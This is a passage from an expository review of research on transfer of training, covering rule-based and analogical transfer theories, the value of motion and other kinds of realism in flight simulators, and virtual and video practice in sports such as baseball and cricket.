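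Singley and Anderson tested on a larger scale whether shared rules predict transfer. They wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in three real programs. Some rules applied to all three programs and others to only one or two. People then learned the programs in different orders. According to the National Academies chapter, the savings in learning the second program strongly supported the predictions from shared rules.

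Counting shared rules can predict zero transfer but never negative transfer, so it cannot predict the mistakes people make when they switch from editor A to editor B. With the cursor on the word, A requires Control-D and B requires F1. Anderson's wider model of skill, ACT, can account for these mistakes. In ACT, rules that fit the same situation compete, and practice makes a rule stronger. A long-time user of A will therefore tend to press Control-D in B until the new rule is strong enough. This is Osgood's case of an identical cue with a different response, and a list of rules shows exactly where it will occur.

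Rules can also be narrow. Kessler (1988) compared people who had practiced predicting what computer code would do with people who had practiced writing code to produce a given result. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, report that people were much better in the direction they had practiced. A later study by Pennington and others found the same asymmetry but also some transfer in the other direction, which rules that work in only one direction would not produce. Learners probably remember some of the facts behind a rule and can use them, more slowly, to build another.

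### Practicing the same kind of thinking

According to a related theory from memory research, transfer-appropriate processing, people remember something better when the test calls for the kind of thinking they did while learning it. In 1977 Morris, Bransford and Franks had people study words by attending either to their meaning or to what they rhymed with. Thinking about meaning usually produces better memory, but attending to rhymes worked better when the test was also about rhymes, according to Matuschak's summary in *Transfer-appropriate processing*.

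The value of a study method therefore depends on the test. The National Academies chapter describes a similar result from aviation, where training people to recognize correct flight paths made them better at recognizing those paths but not at producing them (Knerr and others, 1987). A trainee who watches a perfect recording of the view from a cockpit sees the right cues but practices only recognizing them.

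### Noticing that an old solution applies

Learners can have the knowledge a new problem needs and not use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumor will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Before seeing the puzzle, some people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

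The story and the puzzle differ in their surface features, such as soldiers and rays, but share a structure in which weak forces converge on a target from several sides. Pedone (2001) gives typical solution rates from this and later work by Gick and Holyoak. About 10% of people found the converging solution without a story, and about 30% found it after reading the story. Another 50% or so found it after the experimenter hinted that the story might help. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

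The hint added no information about tumors or rays. The people who needed it already had the solution in memory and could adapt it, but they had not noticed that it applied. A test without a hint would have scored them as having learned nothing useful. In another of the 1980 experiments, people had to solve the general's problem themselves, and Davies (2003) reports that 49% thought of dividing the army. The rest did not have that solution to transfer, with or without a hint.

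*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* suggests that noticing is so hard because the similarity that reminds people of an earlier case differs from the similarity that makes the case useful. People are reminded in large part by surface features, but they judge whether an analogy is sound mainly by its structure. A new problem can therefore remind a person of an old one that looks the same but works differently.

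Similarity also depends on how the learner perceives it. *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, by The Learning Scientists, describes experiments in which novices grouped animals. Some put snakes with worms, or shrimp with other sea creatures instead of with other arthropods. The closer a learner placed an animal to a ladybug, the more likely that learner was to conclude that ladybugs undergo metamorphosis. The novices' groupings predicted transfer, even though they did not match the researchers' categories. An instructor therefore cannot assume that a student will recognize the underlying similarity between two emergencies.

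Simulator sessions often unintentionally hint at which procedure to use. If a session is scheduled as "engine failures", the student practices the procedure but not recognizing when to use it. Charney and Reder (1987), whose work the National Academies chapter discusses, proposed that this recognition is part of a skill, and that training leaves it out when the right procedure is always obvious.

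### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

Psychologists call transfer between closely similar tasks near and transfer between very different ones far, but a pair of tasks can be near in one respect and far in another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blame much of the long dispute about far transfer on researchers who compared unlike cases. They propose nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers:

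- **Learned skill:** a fixed procedure, such as a checklist, or a general principle, such as why a wing stalls.
- **Performance change:** whether the researcher looks for more speed, more accuracy or a better choice of method.
- **Memory demands:** whether someone tells the person which skill to use, or the person must recall it and see that it fits.

The other six concern when and where:

- **Knowledge domain:** from one aircraft to another, or from chess to business.
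- **Physical context:** from a training center to a cockpit.
- **Temporal context:** later the same day, or years afterward.
- **Functional context:** from an exercise to a flight with passengers aboard.
- **Social context:** from working alone to working in a crew.
- **Modality:** from reading about a maneuver to flying it.

In this scheme, the fortress experiments changed the knowledge domain a lot but little else. People read the story and worked on the puzzle in similar surroundings, with little time between. If 30% noticed the connection under those conditions, fewer would probably notice it months later in a hospital. Moving from a good flight simulator to a real aircraft involves almost no change of domain, but often a long delay and much higher stakes.

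Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is a mistake to estimate one effect size for all far transfer. Their list of dimensions helps researchers describe a test and spot what it left out. But they can't use it to predict how much transfer will drop with a step along any dimension, so it can't replace a theory of elements.

### Judging similarity in advance

The main objection to all of these theories is that researchers tend to judge how similar two tasks were after they know whether training transferred. They then treat transfer as proof that the tasks shared elements and a lack of transfer as proof that they didn't, so no result can count against the theory. The National Academies chapter calls this reasoning circular.

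Before Osgood, one popular hypothesis held that interference is greatest at some intermediate degree of similarity, but it did not specify which. When John McGeoch's experiments found that interference kept rising up to the most similar words he could use, he suggested that they might have reached only the low point of the curve. Osgood objected that any result could fit some part of such a curve. His own theory partly shared the problem. He admitted that one way of measuring similarity, by how readily a response spreads from one cue to another, was circular, because that spread is itself a form of transfer.

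The best reply to the charge of circularity is to analyze both tasks before anyone trains on them. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) did this with two editors that differed only in whether the user named the action or the object first. A model made of production rules gave numerical predictions of training time, and the experiment confirmed them. Steinberg's study also avoids circularity, because he sorted the adjectives into similar, unrelated and opposed before he tested anyone. The results could therefore contradict the theory, and they did.

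This reply works best for tasks like text editing, where the goals are explicit and every action is a keystroke. Even then, analysts have to choose how finely to divide a task, and that choice changes the percentage of overlap. The elements can also change as a person practices, as they do in letter arithmetic, so an analysis of how beginners do a task may not fit experts. A complete list of rules would be far harder to write for a surgeon's sense of when to stop cutting, or an officer's judgment of an enemy's intentions. The analysis is harder still when the target task does not exist yet, as in judging future AI systems, because nobody can inspect the task to see what it shares with the practice.

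## Which kinds of realism in a simulator help

A designer who cannot list in advance what a simulator must share with the real task may decide to copy as much of the real thing as possible. Copying is expensive, though, and some of it may teach trainees nothing. Researchers call the closeness of the copy "fidelity", and they distinguish several kinds:

- Physical fidelity is how closely a device looks, feels and moves like the real equipment.
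- Functional fidelity is how closely the device's responses to a trainee's actions match those of the real equipment.
- Cognitive fidelity is how closely an exercise demands the same perception, reasoning and decisions as the real task.

A device can rate high on one of these and low on another.

| Device | Physical fidelity | Functional fidelity | Cognitive fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-size paper drawing of a cockpit | Correct layout, but flat and still | None, unless an instructor calls out readings | High for learning the order of a checklist, almost none for holding an altitude |
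| Flight program on a desktop computer | Low, with a small screen and a generic stick | High, if the program models the airplane accurately | High for planning a descent by instruments, low for judging a landing by eye |
| Moving-base simulator, a full cockpit on a platform that moves | High, within the limits of the platform | High | High if the pilot must work out what has failed, lower if the instructor has announced it |

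As the last column suggests, a simulator's cognitive fidelity depends on the task being practiced. A mechanic learning to trace electrical faults in an aircraft could practice on a diagram that shows the voltage at any point the mechanic selects. The diagram looks nothing like the aircraft, but finding the fault takes much the same reasoning.

In 1954 Ornstein, Nichols and Flexman found that simulators worked best for mostly procedural exercises, and less well for tasks that depend on continuous control by sight and feel. This may be because procedures need little physical fidelity, while feel is hard to copy.

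### What motion could add

Researchers have argued about simulator motion for decades, partly because it is expensive and widely used. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies roughly 800 training devices, and about 80% of them have platforms that can slide and tilt in every direction, according to Zaal, Schroeder and Chung in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*. An association of regional airlines estimated that a full platform adds 25% to a simulator's rental rate, according to a 2011 review by Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*.

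Pilots feel two kinds of motion. Maneuver motion, such as the roll into a turn, results from their own control inputs, so they expect it and can check it on the instruments. Disturbance motion is caused by something else, such as a gust or a failed engine. Feeling the motion is more useful in this case, because a pilot can notice a sudden push without looking at anything.

However, the body senses sustained motion poorly. The receptors that sense movement adapt to a steady turn and stop signaling it. When the pilot then levels the wings, the plane can seem to be turning in the opposite direction. Instructors therefore teach pilots to trust their instruments over their bodies.

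A platform on the ground cannot reproduce sustained forces, such as the extra weight pilots feel in a turn. In a real, well-flown turn, pilots do not slide sideways, but a simulator that stayed tilted throughout would make them slide toward the low side. Designers avoid this with "washout" motion, which tilts the cockpit so that the pilot feels the turn begin, then levels it too slowly for the pilot to notice.

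A good view out of the simulator's windows can also create a sense of movement by itself. In one experiment that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe, airline pilots reported feeling motion more than 70% of the time when the simulator was still.

### Beginners tested in a real airplane

The experiment by Jacobs and Roscoe in which a motionless simulator lost money for a flight school also included two groups that trained with motion. *Simulator Cockpit Motion and the Transfer of Initial Flight Training* (Jacobs, 1976) gives the full results. The students were young men who had never flown. Three groups of nine each spent a little over seven hours in the simulator, and a control group of nine trained only in the airplane. All four groups then practiced 11 maneuvers in a Piper Cherokee Arrow until they met a set standard.

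One simulator group had normal washout motion, and another had none. For the third, the cockpit tilted with realistic timing and strength but in a random direction, so it often rolled left when the simulated airplane rolled right. This group was meant to show whether pilots can sense from motion which way the airplane is moving or only that something has changed.

| Training before the airplane | Errors in simulator | Practice in airplane (minutes) | Errors in airplane |
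|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 182.4 | 90.0 |
| Normal motion | 95.5 | 69.8 | 46.5 |
| No motion | 125.6 | 80.0 | 56.4 |
| Random direction | 120.9 | 111.2 | 59.9 |

These are averages per student, adjusted for differences in aptitude. The airplane minutes exclude the trials in which students showed they had met the standard.

Normal motion clearly made the simulator easier to fly, but the three simulator groups (normal motion, no motion and random motion) did not differ reliably in the airplane. Students who trained without motion needed about ten more minutes of practice than those with normal motion, a difference that could easily be chance. No one in the random-motion group noticed anything odd about the motion, even when Jacobs asked directly.

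The random group saved the least time, and its saving over the control group fell just short of statistical significance. Wrong motion may therefore be worse than none, but groups of nine are too small to settle that. Normal motion may also have helped students with lower aptitude scores. They tended to need more attempts in the airplane than other students if they had trained without it, but aptitude made little difference among students who had trained with it.

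An earlier experiment by Jefferson Koonce, which also tested pilots in a real airplane, shows that simulator scores can be misleading. Koonce gave 90 instrument pilots a flight check in a simulator on two days and in an airplane on the third. The simulator had no motion for a third of the pilots and one of two kinds of motion for the rest. The pilots with motion scored better in the simulator, but those without it improved most when they moved to the airplane. This is good evidence that motion can raise performance during practice without a matching gain later, but only weak evidence that motion harmed learning, because the differences between the groups' scores in the airplane fell just short of statistical significance.

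### Airline pilots tested in a moving simulator

Results from beginners in light airplanes may not apply to airline pilots, whose aircraft are larger and more stable. No one has compared airline pilots trained with and without simulator motion by testing them in a real airliner. The best evidence comes from four experiments by the FAA and the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research center. These were quasi-transfer studies, which tested pilots in a full flight simulator with its motion on.

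*Simulator Fidelity* (Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment with 42 crews from a regional airline. The crews practiced engine failures during takeoff, in poor visibility and a crosswind, with the simulator's motion platform either on or off. Pilots and instructors did not know that the experiment was about motion. In the final test, the two groups' average grades did not differ. When pilots continued the takeoff after the failure, those trained with motion held their speed better, but their pitch and yaw (nose up or down, and left or right) varied more.

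This result is weaker because the simulator's platform barely reproduced the sideways push a pilot feels when one engine fails and the airplane swings. A follow-up study found that nine other approved simulators were similar. The experiment may therefore be a fair test of the motion that airlines were buying, but it could not show what better motion would do.

For the second experiment, NASA engineers retuned the platform of a Boeing 747 simulator to improve the sideways push. Pilots with motion now reacted to some engine failures 0.3 to 0.4 seconds sooner than pilots without it during the first check and the training. The advantage disappeared once everyone had motion. The pilots who had trained without it used the new cue immediately, so they had not needed to practice with it. In landings with one engine out, they also followed the path to the runway more accurately than those trained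 with motion, even in the final test.

*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* reports the third experiment, in which newly hired pilots learned to fly the Boeing 717. After training with motion, they controlled their airspeed better following an engine failure and made smaller movements of the control column. In the fourth experiment, Sparko and colleagues compared a full flight simulator with a cheaper device that had a moving seat. The two groups did not differ in reaction time even during training, so the seat seems to have been enough to alert pilots.

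Bürki-Cohen and colleagues conclude in their 2011 review that these experiments found no relevant benefit from training with motion. Some of the reviewers ran the experiments themselves, and they argue strongly against the largest American pilots' union, which wants to keep motion. The union objected that pilots trained without motion had merely adapted to its absence. That seems to be true, but if pilots readapt as soon as motion returns, the objection gives little reason to train them with it.

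The union also doubted that a moving simulator can stand in for an airplane. It cannot do so completely, but quasi-transfer studies test pilots in the moving simulator, which favors those who trained in it. Those pilots still show no consistent advantage, which is fairly persuasive evidence against a training benefit from motion, at least for large, stable aircraft.

### Combining the experiments

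Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, report the benefit of motion as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

Vaden and Hall (2005) found only seven usable studies. Neal and colleagues note that four tested pilots in real aircraft and three in simulators. The average effect was 0.16 in favor of motion. If scores follow a normal curve, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of pilots trained without it. The result was not statistically significant, and five of the seven studies were from before 1982, when motion systems and visual displays were much cruder.

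De Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012) collected 24 effect sizes and separated them by trainee, task and test. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues give these figures from a version that preceded publication:

| Studies included | Effect of motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Airplane maneuvers | 0.07 |
| Airplane disturbances, such as gusts | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
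| Test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

The gains were mainly among beginners and in tasks where the aircraft was unstable or something outside pushed it off course. A small drift in a hovering helicopter grows quickly if the pilot does not correct it, so feeling it early is useful. In a large airplane in steady flight, the pilot has time to see the change on an instrument.

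These rows overlap, and the last two make the others harder to interpret. The large effects of simulator motion came from tests in the same kind of moving simulator that the trainees had practiced in, so some of the advantage could be familiarity with the machine. The effect in real aircraft was close to zero. The published version reports "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", as quoted in AVweb's *Simulator Training*.

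That could mean that the benefit does not transfer to real aircraft. Or researchers who tested in real aircraft may have mostly chosen gentle maneuvers, because they could not safely fail an engine on takeoff. Weather and other differences between flights would also have hidden small effects. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations, because its 24 effect sizes are spread over different trainees, tasks and test methods. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues add that the meta-analysis combined very different equipment from over forty years.

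### NASA's test of larger and smaller motion

One possible reason for the weak results is that ordinary platforms move too little. Zaal and colleagues tested this in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which can move about ten times as far as a typical training simulator. They divided 61 private and other non-airline pilots into four groups, which trained with no motion, a small platform's motion, a large platform's motion or the NASA simulator's full motion. All the pilots then flew one final run of each of four difficult airliner tasks with full motion, again in a simulator rather than an aircraft.

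Training motion had at least a marginally significant effect on seven of 17 measures. Chance alone would produce one or two, so motion in training probably did change something, but the direction varied:

- **Recovery from a high-altitude stall:** pilots who had trained with no motion or a small platform typically set off another stall warning during the recovery, while those who had trained with more motion typically did not.
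- **Engine failure on takeoff:** pilots who had trained without motion pressed the rudder pedal after 1.58 seconds on average, compared with 2.05 seconds for those who had trained with full motion.
- **Recovery from a steep bank:** pilots who had trained without motion put less strain on the aircraft than those who had trained with the small platform.
- **Landing:** touchdown positions differed between the groups, but not in any consistent order.

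Zaal and colleagues suggest that in the stall, motion let pilots feel the nose begin to move and correct it early. In the engine failure, pilots who trained without motion may have learned to watch the view and the instruments more closely, and kept the habit. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately.

The stall result deserves more weight than the others because 56 of the 57 pilots in that analysis reached the required standard on the task. Only eight of 55 reached it on the landing, and about half did on the other two tasks. Results from partly learned tasks may be a poor guide to the effects of finished training. The pilots also knew when each emergency was coming, which would have reduced the value of an early warning.

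The experiment was also the first test of new numerical criteria for motion, which set limits on how much of the aircraft's movement a platform reproduces and how far the timing is off. At the time, evaluators judged motion mostly by feel. The small and large platform settings roughly spanned the proposed limits, and the better setting generally improved ratings and performance as expected, most clearly in the stall. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung continued this work in *Objective Motion Cueing Criteria Investigation Based on Three Flight Tasks*, in which 12 airline pilots flew under four motion conditions. Their study can help show which settings let pilots fly well in a simulator, but not which settings teach them most.

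The criteria could also make the research easier to interpret. AVweb reports that, according to de Winter and colleagues, there were no formal guidelines for motion settings, and some operators adjusted them by trial and error. Two studies of simulator motion may therefore have tested quite different motion settings.

### Matching realism to the learner

In 1988 the instructional designer Stephen Alessi proposed that the best level of fidelity rises with the learner's skill. A beginner in a fully realistic cockpit faces dozens of instruments, radio calls and changing weather before learning to hold the airplane level. The extra realism may slow early learning, and a skill the student has not learned cannot transfer. An advanced student can handle the detail and needs to practice with it.

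*The influence of visualization on control performance in a flight simulator* (2014) found that people made larger control errors and reported a heavier workload with a complex, realistic scene than with a simplified version of the same task. But the study measured performance in the simulator, which can differ from learning.

In *Exposure to Disturbance Motion During Practice*, O'Malley, Rajagobal and colleagues (2016) did test later performance, though again in a simulator. Seventy-five students with no flying background steered through rings in a virtual sky, some practicing with gusts of wind and some without. Everyone then faced gusts on a moving platform. The groups did not differ in overall accuracy, but those who had practiced in calm air made smaller joystick movements, which may be a more efficient way to fly. O'Malley and colleagues suggest teaching control in easy conditions first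 and adding gusts later.

In de Winter's analysis, simulator motion helped beginners but not experienced pilots. Alessi's rule would predict the reverse if realism were a single quantity. More likely, some realistic details give beginners information they can use, while others distract them. Experienced pilots already know what an engine failure feels like, so they have little left to learn from the motion platform.

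In medicine, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed studies of cheap and costly simulators for skills such as listening to the heart and surgical technique. Trainees who used the costly ones generally did little or no better. If a plastic tube lets a student practice the important steps of a procedure, adding lifelike skin may not help.

Instruction can matter more than the simulator's realism, as seems to have happened with the crude visual trainer that helped private pilots but not military ones. Neal and colleagues summarize a 1973 review of 24 transfer studies in which Gilbert Valverde reached a similar view. He thought the studies disagreed partly because researchers had not measured the instructor's role, or had taught simulator and aircraft lessons in different sequences.

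Virtual reality headsets offer a wide, detailed view at low cost but no movement, which makes the choice between kinds of realism more pressing. *Beyond Full Flight Simulators* (2025) examines adding small motion platforms to headsets for helicopter training, because the lack of motion could make initial training less effective. Helicopters are a sensible place to try this, given the large effect in de Winter's analysis.

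In airplane simulators, better visuals may be more likely to help than a motion seat. Walker, in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, found that a motion seat had no significant effect on pilots' performance in 13 of 18 cases, worsened it in four and improved it in one. Better visuals improved some aspects of every maneuver. The study measured performance in simulators, so its results do not show how much pilots would have gained in the air.

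### When more realism is worth paying for

The strongest reason to add a cue is that trainees would respond differently without it. The extra stall warnings in the NASA experiment may be an example, because pilots who could not feel the nose move may have learned to correct its movement too late. A missing cue can do more serious harm in training for upsets, in which an aircraft tips far outside its normal attitude.

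Assessment may also need more realism than training does. In the 747 experiment, pilots first checked without motion reacted to an engine failure about 0.4 seconds later than those first checked with motion, although both groups had been flying the same type of airplane. An examiner using a motionless simulator could therefore slightly underrate a competent pilot. The simulator may also affect how examiners grade, since in the first Volpe experiment pilots' control of pitch and speed helped predict their grades mainly when the platform was moving. Average grades were still the same with and without motion, so the practical harm may be small.

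Experienced pilots are not necessarily experts at every flying task. Automation now does much of the flying, and de Winter and colleagues suggest that an airline captain may be close to a beginner at controlling an aircraft by hand in a violent gust. If so, an average effect of zero for experienced pilots could hide a benefit on the tasks they rarely practice.

A finding of "no difference" may also mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.16, a simple comparison would need about 600 pilots in each group. With nine per group, as in Jacobs's experiment, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 for the same chance of detection, and with 20 per group about 0.9. The first Volpe team calculated how small a difference their experiment could detect and judged that it would catch any that mattered in operation. That is a reasonable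 defense, but it depends on their judgment of which differences matter.

A school can sometimes decide without knowing whether a small effect is real. If the ten minutes of flying that motion appeared to save Jacobs's students were a real saving, it would be worth less than $5 per student at the prices Hopkins gave for that experiment. A 25% surcharge on the simulator hours would cost about $20. This calculation does not apply to emergencies such as an engine failure, where a small gain is valuable for reasons other than the flying time it saves.

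## Keeping perception and action together in sports practice

Practicing cricket batting against a machine that fires balls at match speed has high physical fidelity in most respects, because the batter takes a full swing at a real ball with a real bat. But it leaves out the bowler, cricket's equivalent of a baseball pitcher. Skilled batters watch the bowler's movements and start preparing before the ball leaves the hand, and a machine gives them no such movements to watch. *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport* (Pinder, Davids and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which cricketers began moving later against a machine than against a live bowler, and the timing of their strokes changed. Long practice against a machine could therefore teach batters to wait for the ball.

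### Practice as a sample of competition

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1950s that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. A researcher studying how batters perform in matches should not test them only against machines, just as a researcher studying batters in general should not test only beginners. Brunswik used the term "representative design" for experiments whose conditions match those to which the results should apply.

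His term "ecological validity" originally meant how well a cue indicates something that a person cannot observe directly. If a bowler's wrist position usually reveals which way the ball will turn, wrist position has high ecological validity. Many psychologists now use the term for how well an experiment generalizes, but the original meaning is still useful to anyone building a simulator. If a virtual bowler's wrist moves realistically but its movement is unrelated to where the ball goes, the simulator may look convincing and still teach batters to ignore a useful cue.

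Pinder and colleagues applied Brunswik's idea to coaching and called the result "representative learning design". They propose testing practice tasks for functionality and action fidelity. A task has functionality if learners can pursue their goal using information comparable to that available in competition. It has action fidelity if it produces the same movements and decisions as competition.

The ball machine does not meet the functionality criterion because there is no bowler, and it also reduces action fidelity because batters move later than they do against a bowler. A batter who watches film of a bowler and presses a button gets much of the right information but does not practice the action. In one soccer test, players took real shots at a plywood goalkeeper, but they had no reason to watch it because it never moved.

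Researchers can measure action fidelity before anyone trains by comparing people's movements in practice and in competition, so this test of similarity is not circular. But a mismatch in movement does not prove that practice is useless. *Transfer of Training from Virtual to Real Baseball Batting* (Gray, 2017) describes a juggling simulator in which people controlled simulated hands on a flat display and could slow the balls down. People who trained with both the simulator and real balls later juggled better at high speed than people who had trained only with real balls, even though the simulator did not reproduce juggling movements accurately.

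### Answering with a word or with a movement

Perception-action coupling is the mutual adjustment of what people perceive and how they move. A tennis player returning a serve looks and moves at the same time. The first step changes the player's view of the ball, and the new view guides the next step. In *Training decision making in sports using virtual reality*, Connolly, Alder and colleagues (2025) describe swinging a bat at a moving virtual ball as highly coupled, unlike swinging the same bat at the sound of a beep.

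One argument for keeping perception and action together comes from neuroscience. The brain uses partly separate visual pathways for recognizing things and for guiding movement, so someone who only names the direction of a shot may get little practice at the kind of seeing that a save requires. Pinder and colleagues use this argument against experiments in which athletes respond to video with words or buttons. They also cite a study by Dicks, Button and Davids, in which soccer goalkeepers facing penalty kicks behaved differently when they had to stop the ball than when they only had to give a spoken answer or simulate a save.

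Travassos, Araujo and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise effects on decision-making in sport are constrained by requisite response behaviours*, pooled 111 effect sizes from studies of 882 experts and non-experts. The experts' advantage was clearer when participants performed real sporting actions, and when they did so in the sport's natural setting. This suggests that a button-press test can understate an expert's skill. The analysis compared experts with non-experts rather than comparing training methods, so it doesn't show that button-press training fails. An athlete might learn something useful from a video even if a video test measures skill poorly.

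### Gray's baseball experiment

Gray's study tested whether virtual batting practice improves real batting. He randomly assigned 80 male high school players, aged 17 or 18, to four groups of 20. Three groups had two extra 45-minute sessions a week for six weeks, with 30 pitches in each session, for a total of 360. The fourth had only its normal team practice.

The simulator was a basic one in which players faced a single screen showing a pitcher, a field and an approaching ball, and swung a real bat with a motion sensor on its end. The screen did not show the bat, and the ball disappeared about five feet before it reached the player.

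The ordinary virtual group practiced much as players do on a field. Every pitch came down the middle, and players faced blocks of ten pitches of one type, either fastballs, curveballs or changeups (which are slower). The real-practice group followed the same schedule with real balls from a pitching machine. For the adaptive group, the simulator mixed the three types unpredictably and adjusted the difficulty. The next pitch of the same type was 2 miles per hour faster after a hit and 2 miles per hour slower after a failure. Once the program had identified the speed at which a player began to fail, it varied the height of the pitches in the same way, and then their sideways position.

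All the players took three tests before training and again about two weeks after it: batting in the simulator, batting on a field against a pitching machine, and recognizing pitches from the first 150 milliseconds of flight. The tests produced eight measures. The gain in real hits below is each group's own improvement, expressed as Cohen's d.

| Group | Gain in real hits (d) | Measures that improved significantly (of 8) | Players who went beyond high school baseball (of 20) |
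|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive virtual practice | 1.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary virtual practice | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Real practice | 0.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Normal team practice only | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

The adaptive group improved more than the real-practice group at both hitting real balls and leaving bad pitches alone. No group's scores had fallen significantly a month later. The last column shows the number of players who completed at least one full season at a higher level, such as college baseball, within five years.

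Gray also compared how often players reached base in league games the following season. This is a much better criterion than the field test because the players faced human pitchers. The adaptive group did clearly better than the ordinary virtual group and the group with no extra practice. It also outperformed the real-practice group by 0.7 standard deviations, but that difference was not significant after Gray corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in how many players went on to a higher level, eight versus three, is also weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that adaptive virtual practice improves real batting, but weaker evidence that it is better than the same amount of practice with a machine.

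Gray concludes that simply repeating hits in a simulator transfers poorly. The results support this for judging which pitches to swing at, since the group that did ordinary virtual practice did not improve significantly at this on the field. The results are less clear for hitting. That group's average gain in real hits was as large as the real-practice group's, but it varied more from player to player and so did not reach significance.

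Both virtual groups used the simulator and swung a real bat at a moving ball, so neither the simulator's novelty nor coupling alone can explain why the adaptive group did so much better. Brunswik's idea offers a possible explanation. A batter who has just seen five curveballs down the middle knows what is coming next, which is not true in a game. The adaptive group had to recognize each pitch and judge where it was going, so its practice was a better sample of what batters face. But its practice also stayed close to the limit of each player's ability, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The experiment also had no group that practiced adaptively with real balls, because Gray considered this too impractical for teams to adopt.

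### Other tests on the field

Few studies of virtual sports training measure real play. *Effects of immersive training on sports perceptual-cognitive skills* (Gala, Pizzoli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 controlled studies, only five of which count as tests of transfer to the field. Two of the five, Gray's and a basketball study by Pagé and others, had promising results. The other three found no lasting or statistically significant benefit. Gala and colleagues conclude that there is "currently no evidence of transfer to actual on-field performance", which is hard to reconcile with their description of Gray's results. "No consistent evidence" would be more accurate.

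The results do not consistently favor training that keeps perception and action together. In two golf studies by Harris and others, novices practiced putting in virtual reality, where what they saw guided their action, but their real putting did not improve significantly. In one of these studies, training did improve how steadily they looked at their target. Each study had only one session of 30 or 40 putts, which may have been too little. In Pagé's study, basketball players spent four days watching clips, without playing, and learned to choose where a player should move. Some watched on a flat screen and others watched 360-degree video in a headset. The headset group then made better choices on a real court, even in plays it had not practiced.

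Connolly and colleagues compared six transfer studies according to how athletes responded during training. In three, athletes performed real sporting actions, and two of these studies showed clear transfer. In the other three, athletes answered aloud or only watched, and the results were more mixed, although Pagé's was positive. Connolly and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with the ecological view but draw no strong conclusion. There were few studies, and the first three also used interactive simulators, while the others used 360-degree video that did not react to the athlete.

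*Effects of virtual reality training on racket sports performance* (Liu, Hanafi and colleagues, 2026) pooled six controlled trials in tennis and table tennis and found a larger average effect, an improvement of 0.78 standard deviations. However, the estimated range for the effect in a future study was −0.01 to 1.57. Some of the trials measured balance or reaction time instead of play. Only one used a competitive rating, and with 23 players, its result was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

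### Learning from video without moving

Video anticipation training is the main challenge to the view that practice must couple perception and action. In the usual method, temporal occlusion, an athlete watches an opponent prepare to serve, pitch or shoot, and the screen goes black before the ball's flight. The athlete says, writes or acts out a prediction of where the ball will go, then sees the full clip. This trains the athlete to read the opponent's body, which isn't possible with a ball machine.

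Two accounts of skill lead to different predictions about video training. On the ecological account, which underlies representative learning design, skill lies in the link between information and movement, so practice without the movement should do little to improve play, even if it raises scores on a video test. On the cognitive account, an athlete who learns to read an opponent gains knowledge that can guide many responses, so training should transfer if the video contains the right cues, whether or not the athlete moves. Both accounts imply that an unrealistic video would be poor practice.

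*Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training* (Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies with 248 participants, from novices to international players. Compared with control groups, trained athletes improved by 1.26 standard deviations on video tests and 0.85 on field tests that required real responses. The difference between these two gains was not significant. In one study, eight elite soccer players trained on video of match play, then took tests on video and in small-sided games. The average effect across both kinds of test was 1.48.

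These figures are evidence that practice without movement can transfer, but they are less useful for estimating how much it helps. The groups had only 5 to 15 people each, and one of two checks suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. Field tests also differ from competitive matches. One study in the analysis, by Gorman and Farrow, trained skilled basketball players and found no clear advantage in competitive games, according to *Perceptual-cognitive training in basketball* (2026).

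In team sports, the benefit of perceptual-cognitive training appears to be smaller on the court than in the laboratory. *Effects of Perceptual-Cognitive Training on Anticipation and Decision-Making Skills in Team Sports* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of experienced athletes, about half of which used spoken or keyboard responses. Accuracy improved by 1.51 standard deviations in the laboratory but 0.65 on the court. Almost any theory, including the ecological account, would predict such a drop, because the laboratory tests were closer to the training. Play on a court also varies more for reasons unrelated to training, which makes the same improvement look smaller in standard deviations.

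Video can also train the wrong skill. *Current Issues in Perceptual Training* (2019) describes a soccer experiment by North and others in which watching match sequences improved players' memory for patterns of play but not their ability to anticipate what would happen next. Like memory for chess positions, this memory may be a sign of expertise rather than a cause.

Müller and colleagues explain the successes of video training by dividing batting into two stages. A cricket batter first uses the bowler's movements to decide whether to step forward or back, then uses the ball's flight to guide the bat. Video can train the first stage, and a batter who steps correctly has more time for the second. If this is right, video training should improve footwork more directly than contact with the ball, which would still need practice with a bat.

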